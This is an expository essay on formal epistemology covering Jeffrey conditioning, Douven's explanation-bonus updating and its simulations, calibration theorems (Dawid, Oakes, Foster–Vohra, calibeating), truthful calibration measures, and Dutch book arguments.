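Jeffrey's rule applies only if the glimpse leaves the conditional credences unchanged, a condition called rigidity. It tells the agent something about the ball's colour and nothing else about the urn. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that rigidity fails when an agent learns that something is true and also changes its mind about what makes it true. For example, a naturalist who hears a rustle high in a tree may learn that the wood has owls or foxes, but the height makes owls the likelier reason. (A Bayesian can reply that she learned about a rustle high in a tree, which is more than "owls or foxes".)

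Jeffrey's rule also doesn't specify where the 80% comes from, and the glimpse alone can't determine it. Suppose a reliable witness had already made the agent 90% sure that the ball was violet. A glimpse that also suggests violet should make the agent surer, but setting its credence to 80% would make it less sure. Jeffrey's alternative, virtual evidence, avoids this problem by recording the strength of the glimpse instead of the resulting credence. If the glimpse is four times as likely with a violet ball as with a green one, the agent multiplies its odds on violet by 4. An agent that starts at 50% moves to 80%, and one that starts at 90% moves to about 97%. Demski finds this version more practical, and more intuitive than a credence that jumps to a new value.

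Wolfgang Schwarz suggests another way to set the weights in Jeffrey's rule for an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor. Each sensor state makes the agent certain of an "imaginary" proposition, which stands for that state and has no other content. The agent's prior links these propositions to temperatures, so conditionalizing on one of them gives the weights.

A chess player who looks at a position for another minute may lower her credence that she is winning without observing anything new. Jeffrey called his general view radical probabilism, and Demski defends it in *Radical Probabilism* (2020). On this view, an agent can change its credences without becoming certain of any proposition, and the change need not be rigid or even follow new sensory input. The credences should still obey the laws of probability and have the martingale property, so the agent can't expect its next change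 to go in a particular direction.

This describes real thinking better than a rule that requires a proposition for every update. But it gives much less guidance, because the player could meet both requirements even if her second look didn't improve her judgment.

### A bonus for the best explanation

Radical probabilism loosens conditionalization, while Douven's rival replaces it with a different formula. Inference to the best explanation is the practice of believing whatever would best explain the evidence. Pettigrew notes that conditionalization already captures much of this, because good explanations tend to make the evidence likely, and an agent can also give them higher priors. Douven's rule adds an extra reward:

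P*(H) = ( P(H) × P(E | H) + bonus for H ) / ( the same sum added up over all hypotheses )

The best explanation gets a fixed bonus, tied hypotheses share it, and the others get nothing. With a bonus of zero, this is Bayes' rule. With a bonus of 0.1, drawing a violet ball from the three-ball urn gives the agent a credence of 0.72, the figure the bookmaker exploited. Pettigrew shows that an agent could reach the same credence by conditionalizing only if it believed that an urn with two violet balls out of three yields violet 72% of the time.

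Most of the simulations use eleven possible coins, which land heads 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time, and the agent starts with credence 1/11 in each. Suppose the first toss lands heads. For the all-heads coin, prior times likelihood is 1/11, or about 0.091, and the total over all eleven coins is 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives it a credence of 0.091/0.5, or about 0.18. The best explanation is the coin whose bias is closest to the frequency of heads so far, which here is the all-heads coin. Adding a bonus of 0.1 to its prior times likelihood also raises the total to 0.6, so its credence becomes 0.191/0.6, or about 0.32. The fair coin's credence is then about 0.076, compared with 0.091 under Bayes' rule.

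The bonus depends on all the tosses so far. If the second toss lands tails, the frequency of heads is one half and the bonus moves to the fair coin. A Bayesian agent gets the same answer whether it processes the tosses one at a time or all together, but an agent using Douven's rule may not.

People seem to reason somewhat like this. In an experiment by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants saw ten balls drawn from one of two urns. The first urn held 30 black balls and 10 white, and the second held 15 black and 25 white. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the results and estimated the probability that the first urn was the source. The correct probabilities combined with the explanation ratings predicted these probability estimates better than the correct probabilities alone. In a later analysis, people who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate.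 That may be because people in such experiments often react too weakly to evidence, so anything that strengthens their reaction helps.

### Fast, accurate and calibrated

Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each coin, with a bonus of 0.05, and recorded when each rule first gave the true hypothesis about the coin a credence above 0.9. This happened most often around the 100th toss with the bonus, and usually well after that with Bayes' rule. The bonus rule was also quicker to raise the credence above 0.9 and keep it there. Its average Brier score over the 500 tosses was slightly worse for most coins, but no difference was statistically significant.

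However, a rule can reach high confidence quickly without being reliable. Pettigrew describes a rule that waits until the tenth toss and then becomes certain of the coin whose bias matches the proportion of heads. When it picks the true coin, it always does so at the tenth toss, which beats both of the rules Douven compares on this measure. But if the coin is fair, it picks correctly only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise it stays certain of the wrong coin forever.

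Calibration separates the two rules more clearly than the Brier scores do. Suppose someone picks one of the eleven coins at random and it lands heads every time. Bayes' rule takes 22 tosses to assign the all-heads coin a probability above 0.9, while the rule with a bonus of 0.05 takes 12. But only 73% of the coins that land heads twelve times in a row in this set-up are all-heads coins, which matches the Bayesian's credence at that point. The other agent's credence is 91%, which is higher than the evidence justifies.

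### Tosses in dim light

Trpin and Pellert (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, report a much larger advantage for the bonus. Their two agents watch the same coin tosses in poor light, so they are only partly sure how each toss landed. One uses Jeffrey's rule. The other adds a bonus of 0.1 for the coin that best fits the sides that probably came up. Trpin and Pellert ran 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses each, with 1,000 simulations for each coin at each of five settings. In four settings the agents had a fixed certainty about each outcome, of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and in the fifth their certainty varied from toss to toss. The table shows which coin first got a credence above 0.95.

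| First coin above 0.95 | Jeffrey's rule | Jeffrey's rule with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The true coin | 16% | 49% |
| A wrong coin | 24% | 30% |
| None | 60% | 20% |

The agent with the bonus was also faster, usually by more than 100 tosses. Its average Brier score, with squared errors summed over all eleven coins, fell from 0.35 after 100 tosses to 0.02 after 1,000. The score of the agent with Jeffrey's rule rose from 0.77 to 1.06, so in these simulations it ended up less accurate than an agent that ignored every toss, which would have scored 0.91.

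Neither agent was calibrated. When each agent first became 95% sure of a coin, the one with the bonus was right 62% of the time and the other 40%. An agent that conditionalized on evidence it understood would have been right at least 95% of the time, since the simulations used each coin equally often, matching the prior. So the errors must have come from something other than conditionalization.

The likely cause is how the agents turn glimpses into credences. At a fixed setting of 80%, they assign a credence of 0.8 after every toss to the side that came up, whatever they expected beforehand. If the coin always lands heads, the agent with Jeffrey's rule soon expects heads with probability 0.8. Further tosses then leave its credences unchanged, and it stops learning with a credence of about 0.3 in the all-heads coin. An agent that treated each glimpse as virtual evidence, multiplying the odds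 of heads by 4, would have a credence of 0.98 in the all-heads coin after 50 tosses.

The bonus helps because it uses better information. In Trpin and Pellert's set-up, the side that looks likelier is always the side that came up, so agents who are 80% sure are in fact right every time. The bonus depends on a simple count of those sides, which is a perfect record of the tosses. If the agents misread one toss in five, as their 80% suggests they should, an all-heads coin would seem to land heads 80% of the time, and the bonus would go to the wrong coin. (An agent with virtual evidence would cope with those errors. It would go wrong on some coins in the original set-up, because it would underrate its own eyesight.)

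The simulations still give good reason to be wary of Jeffrey's rule when an agent feeds it the same number every time. In a second set, the agents knew that half of the coins were fair and most of the rest were nearly fair. The agent with the bonus first became more than 95% sure of a wrong coin in 47% of runs, against 3% for the other agent. It recovered, and after 1,000 tosses its Brier score was 0.005, against 0.36 for the other agent. Trpin and Pellert conclude that the bonus suits agents who can expect plenty of evidence, but not those who will see only a little.

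### Winning simulations and losing in expectation

With clearly visible tosses, the bonus rule can beat Bayes' rule in many comparisons even though Bayes' rule has the better expected score. After one toss of an all-heads or all-tails coin, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.76 under Bayes' rule and 0.53 with a bonus of 0.1. The bonus rule does worse on each of the other nine coins. The fair coin, for example, scores 0.95 under Bayes' rule and 1.02 with the bonus. Averaged over all eleven coins, Bayes' rule does better, 0.87 to 0.89, but a researcher who simulated only the two extreme coins would conclude the opposite.

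The average depends on how common each coin is. The agent's prior gives the two extreme coins a combined credence of 2/11, or 18%. If they made up more than a quarter of all coins, with the others equally common, updating with the bonus would give the better average after one toss. But an agent that knew this could build it into its prior and conditionalize, which would do better than both the bonus and conditionalizing from the original prior. The expected-accuracy theorem guarantees that conditionalizing has the best average only when the frequencies of the worlds match the agent's prior, and the designer of a simulation can choose any frequencies.

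Which rule does better also depends on how accuracy is scored. In further simulations, Douven compared the two rules at fixed points between 100 and 1,000 tosses. The bonus rule was more often the more accurate of the two, but the gap was much larger when it was the less accurate. A weather forecaster can get the same result by exaggerating. Suppose it rains on 80% of days, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 90%. The second has the better Brier score on four days out of five, but her average is worse (0.17 against 0.16, where lower is better). Douven thinks it reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to taking a drug that has two chances in three of helping slightly and one in three of doing terrible harm.

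In Douven's most practical simulation, doctors in an intensive care unit receive one test result at a time and try to work out which of eleven conditions a patient has. The patient's risk of death rises during the wait. The right treatment lowers it, and a wrong one raises it. Every doctor treats as soon as the probability of one hypothesis passes 0.9. The simulation began with 200 doctors, a quarter of them Bayesians and the rest using one of three explanatory rules. After each had treated 100 patients, copies of the better half replaced the worse half. Over 100 generations, the Bayesians consistently died out. The fixed-bonus rule did best overall, with a bonus that had shrunk to about 0.01, and about 87% of its patients survived.

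The result depends largely on the fixed threshold. An agent with a bonus passes 0.9 on weaker evidence, so it treats earlier. If treating earlier saves lives, a Bayesian doctor can do the same by acting at a lower credence. Pettigrew makes this reply about a similar game, in which players gain a point for naming the right hypothesis and lose a point for naming a wrong one. Douven has them name a hypothesis at a credence of 0.9, but a Bayesian trying to win would name one at any credence above 0.5. Douven suggests that long-term side effects could justify the doctors' threshold of 0.9, but his simulation scores only survival. The result still suggests that a small bonus can help people who cannot change a threshold that is too strict.

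*Coherence-Based Belief Revision in Evolutionary Computing* (Bartoš, 2026), a master's thesis, describes a similar contest among seven rules in 70 simulated populations of 350 agents. Three of the rules give the bonus to the coin that scores highest on a measure of mutual support among the tosses. Two of these rules took over when the coin's bias was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and Douven's frequency bonus took over at the other seven biases tested. Bayesians died out in every population, after five generations on average.

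This is weak evidence against Bayes' rule. An agent's score is the number of tosses it needs to become confident of the true coin, plus a penalty for inaccuracy. With 200 tosses, slowness can add 201 points, while the worst possible inaccuracy adds about 36. Each population also faced the same coin in every generation, so selection could favour a rule that suited only that coin. A rule that assigned all credence to a bias of 0.3, regardless of the tosses, would have won every contest held with a coin of that bias.

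## What calibration measures and what it can guarantee

Anyone who knows how common each coin is can calculate that Douven's bonus rule is overconfident after a run of heads. With real forecasters, we usually have only a record of their probabilities and the outcomes, and we can check how well the two match. A good match doesn't prove skill, because even someone who knows nothing about the subject can produce one.

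### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rained on 40 of them. Her squared error was 0.09 on each rainy day and 0.49 on each dry day, for an average of 0.33. If she had said 40% each day, the average would have been 0.24. Miscalibration therefore added 0.09 to her average error, which is the square of the gap between her forecast of 0.7 and the observed frequency of 0.4.

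Every Brier score splits in this way. Group the days by forecast, and in each group write p for the forecast, a for the fraction of days with rain, and y for a day's outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Then

(y − p)² = (y − a)² + 2(y − a)(a − p) + (a − p)²

Within a group y averages a, so the middle term averages zero and the first term averages a(1 − a). Averaging over all the days gives

Brier score = average of a(1 − a) + average of (a − p)²

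The average of (a − p)² is the calibration score. The average of a(1 − a) is the refinement score, which is low when the days in each group are almost all wet or almost all dry. The refinement score depends only on how the forecaster sorts the days into groups, not on the probabilities she gives them.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) considers a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a refinement score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, separates the two kinds of day perfectly but is miscalibrated. Her Brier score is 0.0625, all of it from calibration error, so she does much better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

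Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration. If rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days, a forecaster who has noticed this can pick out some days that are 90% likely to be wet and others 90% likely to be dry, and the refinement score within each group is 0.09. If the weather is as random as a fair coin, no way of sorting the days in advance can bring the refinement score much below 0.25.

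Real forecasters can be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes figures from Philip Tetlock's study of pundits. Optimists gave 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. If all the optimists' forecasts were exactly 65%, their Brier score was 0.38, of which 0.25 came from calibration error. They would have scored 0.25 in total by saying 50% every time.

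### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Suppose a forecaster's credences obey the laws of probability, and each evening, after seeing that day's weather, she states her credence that it will rain tomorrow. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

His theorem covers many tests besides grouping days by forecast. An auditor can choose a set of test days by any rule, as long as he decides whether to include each day by the evening before. He might choose the days with a forecast near 30%, or the days that follow rain. If the set grows forever, the forecaster has credence 1 that the difference between the fraction of wet days in it and her average forecast for those days will shrink to zero.

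The proof uses the martingale property. Each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. Given everything she knows the evening before, the forecaster expects an error of zero, because the forecast is her own credence in rain. This holds whatever the earlier errors were, so the errors are uncorrelated and their variances add up as they would for independent coin tosses. An outcome coded 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so after n test days she expects the size of the average error to be at most about 1/(2√n). For 10,000 test days that is half a percentage point.

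This certainty, like the one Belot criticizes, is the forecaster's own, and the agent that settled on 30% for a fair coin had it too. Dawid notes that if the forecaster's model includes the true process and her prior rules out nothing in the model, her forecasts really will be calibrated under mild conditions.

Dawid thought his theorem was a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose the forecaster finds that it rained on only 20% of the days when she said 30%. She can't make the seemingly sensible correction of changing her next 30% to 20%, because that 30% is already her credence given everything she has seen, including her record. Changing it would mean giving two credences to one proposition on the same evidence. Or suppose that each evening she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is equally likely to exceed or not. Under her credences, the results are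 independent tosses of a fair coin, so even if the maximum has exceeded her figure on 80 of the first 100 days, she must still give a credence of 50% to its exceeding the next one.

The theorem also conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids zero credence in anything one can't dismiss as practically impossible. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no realistic forecaster would be certain that she is an exception, yet coherence requires her to give no credence to being miscalibrated. Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence that the theory applies universally. He advised forecasters to treat their own credences like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and modify or discard if it starts to perform badly. He admitted that doing this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to improve later forecasts.

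In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that nobody has the credences the theorem assumes. The forecaster would need a perfect memory, and she would have to list in advance everything she might learn, including meteorological theories nobody has thought of yet, and state how each would change her forecasts. Someone who had done this would already have decided how to respond to a bad record. Kadane thought such a person could reasonably expect to learn everything that can be learned. This is a good defence of the theorem, but Dawid's advice still applies to actual forecasters, who have all considered only some of the possibilities.

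Whether a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated depends heavily on whether she gets feedback. Suppose she has to give credences for 1,000 coin tosses before seeing any of them, and thinks the coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. Her credence in heads is then 0.55 for every toss. She is coherent but expects to be miscalibrated, because she is almost certain that heads will come up on either about 30% or about 80% of the tosses. When the order of the events makes no difference to her, a coherent forecaster without feedback expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent.

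Suppose someone answers a long quiz, states her confidence in each answer, and suspects that she may be miscalibrated. Dawid discusses an argument that she can't regard any two of her answers as independent, because the same person gave both. If she learns that she was overconfident about the height of the Eiffel Tower, she has some reason to doubt her figure for the freezing point of mercury.

### Weather that depends on the forecast

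Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent prior would be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that there is no such prior. A prior fixes a forecast for every possible record of past outcomes, so an adversary who knows the prior can work out each forecast in advance. The adversary then sets the real chance of rain by a formula that always gives a different number from the forecast. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain approaches the formula's number instead of the forecast.

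In the simplest version, the adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain is then 100% on those days and 0% on all others, so every forecast differs from the actual frequency by at least 50 percentage points.

Suppose a forecaster believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, and she starts with her credence spread evenly over all values. After r wet days out of n, she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose also that it rains whenever her forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. Her first six forecasts are then 1/2 (dry), 1/3 (rain), 1/2 (dry), 2/5 (rain), 1/2 (dry) and 3/7 (rain). The weather alternates, and it never rains on a day when she forecasts a 50% chance of rain.

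Each day the adversary picks an outcome to which she gave at most 50%, so her prior probability for the first 100 days of this weather was at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A forecaster can reasonably ignore such a sequence when nothing would produce it, as with actual weather, but not when people read her forecasts and respond to them, as Demski and Garrabrant's road builders did to the map.

### Calibration on any sequence

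The adversary's strategy works only if he knows the forecast before he chooses the weather. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can defeat him by drawing each forecast at random. The adversary may know her method and all her past forecasts, as long as he chooses today's weather without knowing today's draw. Her calibration score then goes to zero on every sequence, except for a negligible chance that her own draws prevent it.

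Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper gives a short proof from game theory. The game lasts a fixed number of days. The adversary chooses the weather, and the forecaster chooses her forecasts from a grid such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on and receives a penalty equal to her calibration score. If he had to announce his strategy at the start, including any randomizing, she could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the grid and keep her penalty low. By the minimax theorem, neither player in a finite game of this kind gains from hearing the other's randomized strategy first. So she has a randomized strategy that keeps the penalty equally low when he announces nothing.

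That proof doesn't construct the strategy, but explicit methods exist, and Foster and Hart describe one of them, forecast hedging, as extremely simple. Suppose that on the days when the forecaster said 40%, there have been 3 more wet days than her forecasts implied, and on the days when she said 50%, there have been 3 fewer. Today she tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, either the surplus at 40% grows by 0.6 or the shortfall at 50% shrinks by 0.5, depending on the coin. If it stays dry, either the surplus shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall grows by 0.5. Whatever the adversary does, the total error rises by only 0.05 on average, and a finer grid makes the rise smaller. If some forecast has no error so far, she uses it. Otherwise she can always find two neighbouring forecasts with a surplus at the lower one and a shortfall at the higher one, because forecasts of 0% can't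 have a shortfall of rain and forecasts of 100% can't have a surplus.

The forecaster in this example has learned nothing about the weather and uses only a record of her past errors. So we can't use calibration to distinguish a meteorologist who knows the true probabilities from someone who knows only the method.

A forecaster can pass more demanding tests and still know nothing about the weather. If two dry days and two wet days alternate forever, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. An auditor would catch her by checking the days that follow two dry ones, since all of those are wet. He could keep adding rules for choosing test days until he had every rule a computer program can express. Foster and Vohra report that a randomized forecaster can pass all of these tests too, and they describe a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. It applies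 to any test that gives a verdict after a finite number of days and that the true probabilities would pass with, say, a 95% chance. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass such a test with a 95% chance, whatever the weather turns out to be.

These results concern tests that a single forecaster passes or fails. No randomized method guarantees a low Brier score on every sequence, so comparing two forecasters' Brier scores over the same days can still show which one knows more.

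### How fast the error can shrink

Theorists measure how quickly a forecaster can become calibrated by grouping days by the forecast she gave, finding the gap in each group between the number of wet days and the number her forecasts implied, and adding up the sizes of the gaps. Over T days, Foster and Vohra's 1998 method keeps the expected total below a constant times T^(2/3). If we ignore the constant, this bound is 10,000 for a million days, or an average gap of one percentage point.

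Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. With a grid of m forecasts over T days, rounding contributes at most about T/m to the total error, and random errors at the m separate values contribute about √(mT). A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the random error. For a million days, the two are equal at m = 100, where each is 10,000.

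Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that a slightly smaller exponent is possible, the first improvement on T^(2/3) in more than two decades. They recast forecasting as a game on a row of cells. The first player points to an empty cell. The second player may erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, and then writes a plus or a minus in it. The first player tries to keep as many signs on the board as possible. Each cell stands for a range of probabilities, and a plus means that forecasts in that range have been too low. If it has rained on more than 60% of the days given a 60% forecast, the forecaster can offset the excess by forecasting 60% on a day when the real chance is lower. This is why the second player may erase pluses to the right of the chosen cell.

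Dagan and colleagues didn't give a value for the new exponent, and their proof supplied no practical algorithm because it relied on the minimax theorem. Zhang (2026) constructs a forecaster that runs in polynomial time, but the number of steps grows roughly as T^3.5, which is about 10²¹ for a million days. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, prove the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288.

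There are also limits that no forecaster can beat. If a fair coin decides the weather, chance alone makes the error grow as √T. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528. Dagan and colleagues then raised it to T^0.54389, using an adversary who doesn't look at past forecasts.

| Bound on the error against the worst adversary | Growth | Value for a million days, ignoring constants |
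|---|---|---|
| Achievable, Foster and Vohra's 1998 method | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Achievable, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.6629 | 9,500 |
| Unavoidable, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.5439 | 1,830 |
| Unavoidable, Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Unavoidable, fair coin | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The best possible exponent therefore lies somewhere between 0.544 and 0.663.

Part of the difficulty is that the standard calibration error treats 50% and 49.99% as unrelated forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) points out that a forecaster who says 50% every day has no calibration error if half the days are wet, but if she changes each forecast by a different tiny amount, every day forms its own group and the error rises to about half the number of days. Smooth calibration avoids this by letting errors at nearby forecasts offset each other. In the example with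 forecasts of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, the standard error after a million days is about 500,000, while the smooth error is less than 5.

The optimal error rate for smooth calibration is now known to be of order √T. Earlier methods achieve this rate, and Ji and Gu, who developed some of the proof ideas with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, show that an adversary can always force an error that large. Their adversary raises the chance of rain when it has already rained more than the forecasts implied, and lowers it when it has rained less. A forecaster who tries to reduce her accumulated error then has to give forecasts that are clearly wrong. Smooth calibration also doesn't require randomizing. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method whose forecasts, on any sequence, would become perfectly calibrated if they were changed by at most 2√T + 1 in total. Over a million days, that is an average change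 of at most about 0.2 percentage points.

### Removing miscalibration without losing skill

A meteorologist could guarantee calibration by following one of these methods, but she would have to ignore what she knows about the weather. Foster and Hart ask whether she can become calibrated without losing her expertise.

If it rained on 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, she can, in hindsight, replace every 70% with 40%. Correcting all her forecasts this way brings her calibration score to zero and leaves her refinement score unchanged. Foster and Hart prove that she can do nearly as well without hindsight by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the *previous* days when she made that forecast. This achieves what they call "calibeating": in the long run, her Brier score falls by at least her old calibration score, regardless of the weather or how erratic her original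 forecasts were.

The agent that forecasts 30% for a fair coin, for example, has a Brier score of 0.29, of which 0.04 is calibration error. The replacement rule soon replaces its forecasts with ones close to 50%, which lowers the score to about 0.25.

This correction is incoherent by Dawid's argument, but it adds very little loss when the forecaster was calibrated all along. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a forecaster who uses Q different numbers over T days, the total loss above the refinement benchmark need only grow as Q × log T, and that no method can do essentially better. With 11 forecast values and a million days, the extra loss is about 150 in total, or 0.00015 per day, apart from a constant factor. A forecaster who takes seriously the chance that her model is wrong has good reason to accept it.

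Chen and colleagues get the result by running a separate learner for each forecast value. The learner for "70%" uses only the days with that forecast and aims to do almost as well as the best single number for those days. Any learning method with this kind of guarantee works. Correcting many forecasters at once to match the best of them adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of their number. The corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but for yes-or-no events they also give a method that is calibrated and calibeats as well as any method can.

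When there are more than two outcomes, correcting each probability separately can produce probabilities that do not sum to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three candidates a 1/3 chance of winning, and her record shows that events she gave 1/3 happened 25% of the time. Changing each 1/3 to 25% would make the probabilities sum to 75%. Calibeating avoids this problem because it replaces the whole list of probabilities with the observed frequencies of the three results, which sum to 100%. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that also casts doubt on correcting probabilities with calibration curves.

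Calibration also matters to people who act on forecasts. Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 40%. If it rains on half the days with a forecast of 30%, she will regret leaving it at home on those days. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts are calibrated if and only if everyone who acts on them in this way avoids such regret in the long run, whatever their gains and losses, as long as these are bounded. The commuter could still do much better with a more refined forecast, since if the forecast is 50% every day, she takes the umbrella on dry days too. The paper also shows that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every other bounded proper score, but calibeating may not, because a forecaster can match another's refinement on the Brier score and fall short of it on a different proper score.

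### When honest forecasts look worse

A forecaster who is paid for low calibration error can gain by misreporting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three blocks of days, say 100 days each. A fair coin decides each day's weather in the first block, every day in the second is dry, and every day in the third is wet. The forecaster knows all this. If she is honest, she forecasts a 50% chance of rain on each day of the first block, 0% in the second and 100% in the third.

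Suppose she forecasts 50% on each of the first 100 days, and 56 turn out wet. That is 6 too many for perfect calibration, and honest forecasts on later days can't change that. But if she also says 50% on 12 later days that she knows will be dry, 56 of her 112 forecasts of 50% will have been followed by rain, and she will be perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score will be worse than if she had forecast those 12 days honestly, because each adds a squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.

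*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced the idea of a truthful calibration measure, one whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score is truthful but isn't a measure of calibration, since even perfect forecasts of a fair coin score 0.25. A calibration measure should also be complete, so that the error of calibrated forecasts shrinks toward zero as the record grows, and sound, so that the error of miscalibrated ones doesn't. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure for forecasts made one after another can be complete, sound and exactly truthful. (Two manuscripts by Dewasurendra independently prove closely related results.)

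Their argument uses an example in which a fair coin decides the weather for n days, after which it is certain to rain for another n. With probability 1/2ⁿ, the first n days are all dry. An honest forecaster then has n forecasts of 50%, all on dry days, followed by n correct forecasts of 100%. If she had kept saying 50%, she would have 2n forecasts of 50%, with rain on exactly half the days. For large n, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error, at least if the order of the days doesn't affect the measure. A forecaster who is honest except after n dry days therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

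For measures that do depend on order, Gokul and colleagues start with a calibrated kind of record and change it, one day at a time, into a miscalibrated kind. The expected error is higher at the end than at the start, so it must rise when some day is changed. On that day, a forecaster with the right history can lower its expected error by misreporting its belief.

The incentive to forecast dishonestly can be extremely small, because it may depend on a history that almost never occurs. Gokul and colleagues construct complete and sound measures under which the honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows. They subtract an allowance for bad luck from an ordinary calibration measure, then add a little of the Brier score. The incentive is large under some existing measures. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic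 Calibration Measures* (2025) cites a case where honest forecasts have an error of order √T under U-calibration, while the best dishonest ones keep it below a constant. Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster can't adjust later forecasts to earlier outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives such a measure for a batch of forecasts that graders check together on a random sample.

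### Drift and feedback

*One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes a forecaster's own probabilities from those of the process that produces the outcomes. Dawid's theorem can make the two look the same, but coherence is a property of the forecaster's probabilities, while frequencies depend on the process. If the forecaster is right each day about the chance of rain given what she knows, the martingale argument applies to the real weather as well as to her beliefs about it.

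A forecaster can give the correct chance of rain every day even if rain has no long-run frequency. Suppose the chance is 90% for 10 days, then 10% for 100 days, then 90% for 1,000, and so on, with each period ten times as long as the one before. If she knows the schedule, her forecasts of 90% and 10% are both calibrated, but the overall fraction of wet days keeps swinging between about 17% and 83%. Lu proves more generally that correct forecasts don't ensure stable frequencies, so a claim about frequency needs a further assumption about what stays the same over time.

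Drift also makes calibration harder for a forecaster who doesn't know the schedule. If the chance of rain never changes, she can forecast the average of past outcomes and keep her calibration error near √T, but this simple method can fail completely when the weather is arbitrary. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, give a method that adjusts to the amount of drift without knowing it in advance. They measure drift by C, the total over all days of the distance between the day's chance of rain and the median chance. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is at most

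√T + (T × C)^(1/3)

For a million days, this bound is about 1,000 with no drift and about 5,600 if every day's chance of rain is 10 percentage points from the median. With the largest possible drift, it is again of order T^(2/3). If the chance of rain is constant within each of W periods, the error is also at most about √(W × T), so a few sudden changes do little harm.

When people react to a forecast, how often the event happens depends on the forecast itself. Suppose a traffic app forecasts a jam on a road with probability p, and drivers avoid the road when p is high, so that the real chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8p. If the app forecasts 90%, which would be right if drivers ignored it, jams occur on 18% of days. If it forecasts 50%, they occur on 50%. Whenever the real chance changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the chance it produces. Oakes's adversary avoids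 this only because his formula for the chance has a jump.

If an app always announced the past frequency of jams, its forecasts would move toward 50% here, even if its designers assumed that the forecasts didn't affect traffic. The app would then look perfectly calibrated, but its record would be a poor guide to the same road without the app, where jams occur on 90% of days.

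## Probabilistic coherence, with and without unlimited computation

Two theorems describe how probabilistic incoherence can harm an agent, one through lost money and the other through lost accuracy. Both assume that the agent knows all the logical relations among the propositions it has beliefs about, but no agent with limited time to think does.

### Sure losses

Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a proposition A and 0.3 in its negation. It considers 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and 30 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if A is false. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets at those prices, the agent pays $1.20 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. If the two credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would profit by buying both tickets from the agent instead.

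The bookmaker who exploited Douven's bonus rule had to know how the agent would update, but here he needs only its present credences. In the 1930s de Finetti proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book of this kind exactly when its credences break the laws of probability. (Researchers now look for such bets against the probabilities that language models state.)

A coherent agent can't lose in every possible world by accepting bets at prices it considers fair. By its own credences, each bet has an expected value of zero, and so does any set of them. This expected value is a weighted average of the results in the possible worlds, so it would be negative if the agent lost in every world.

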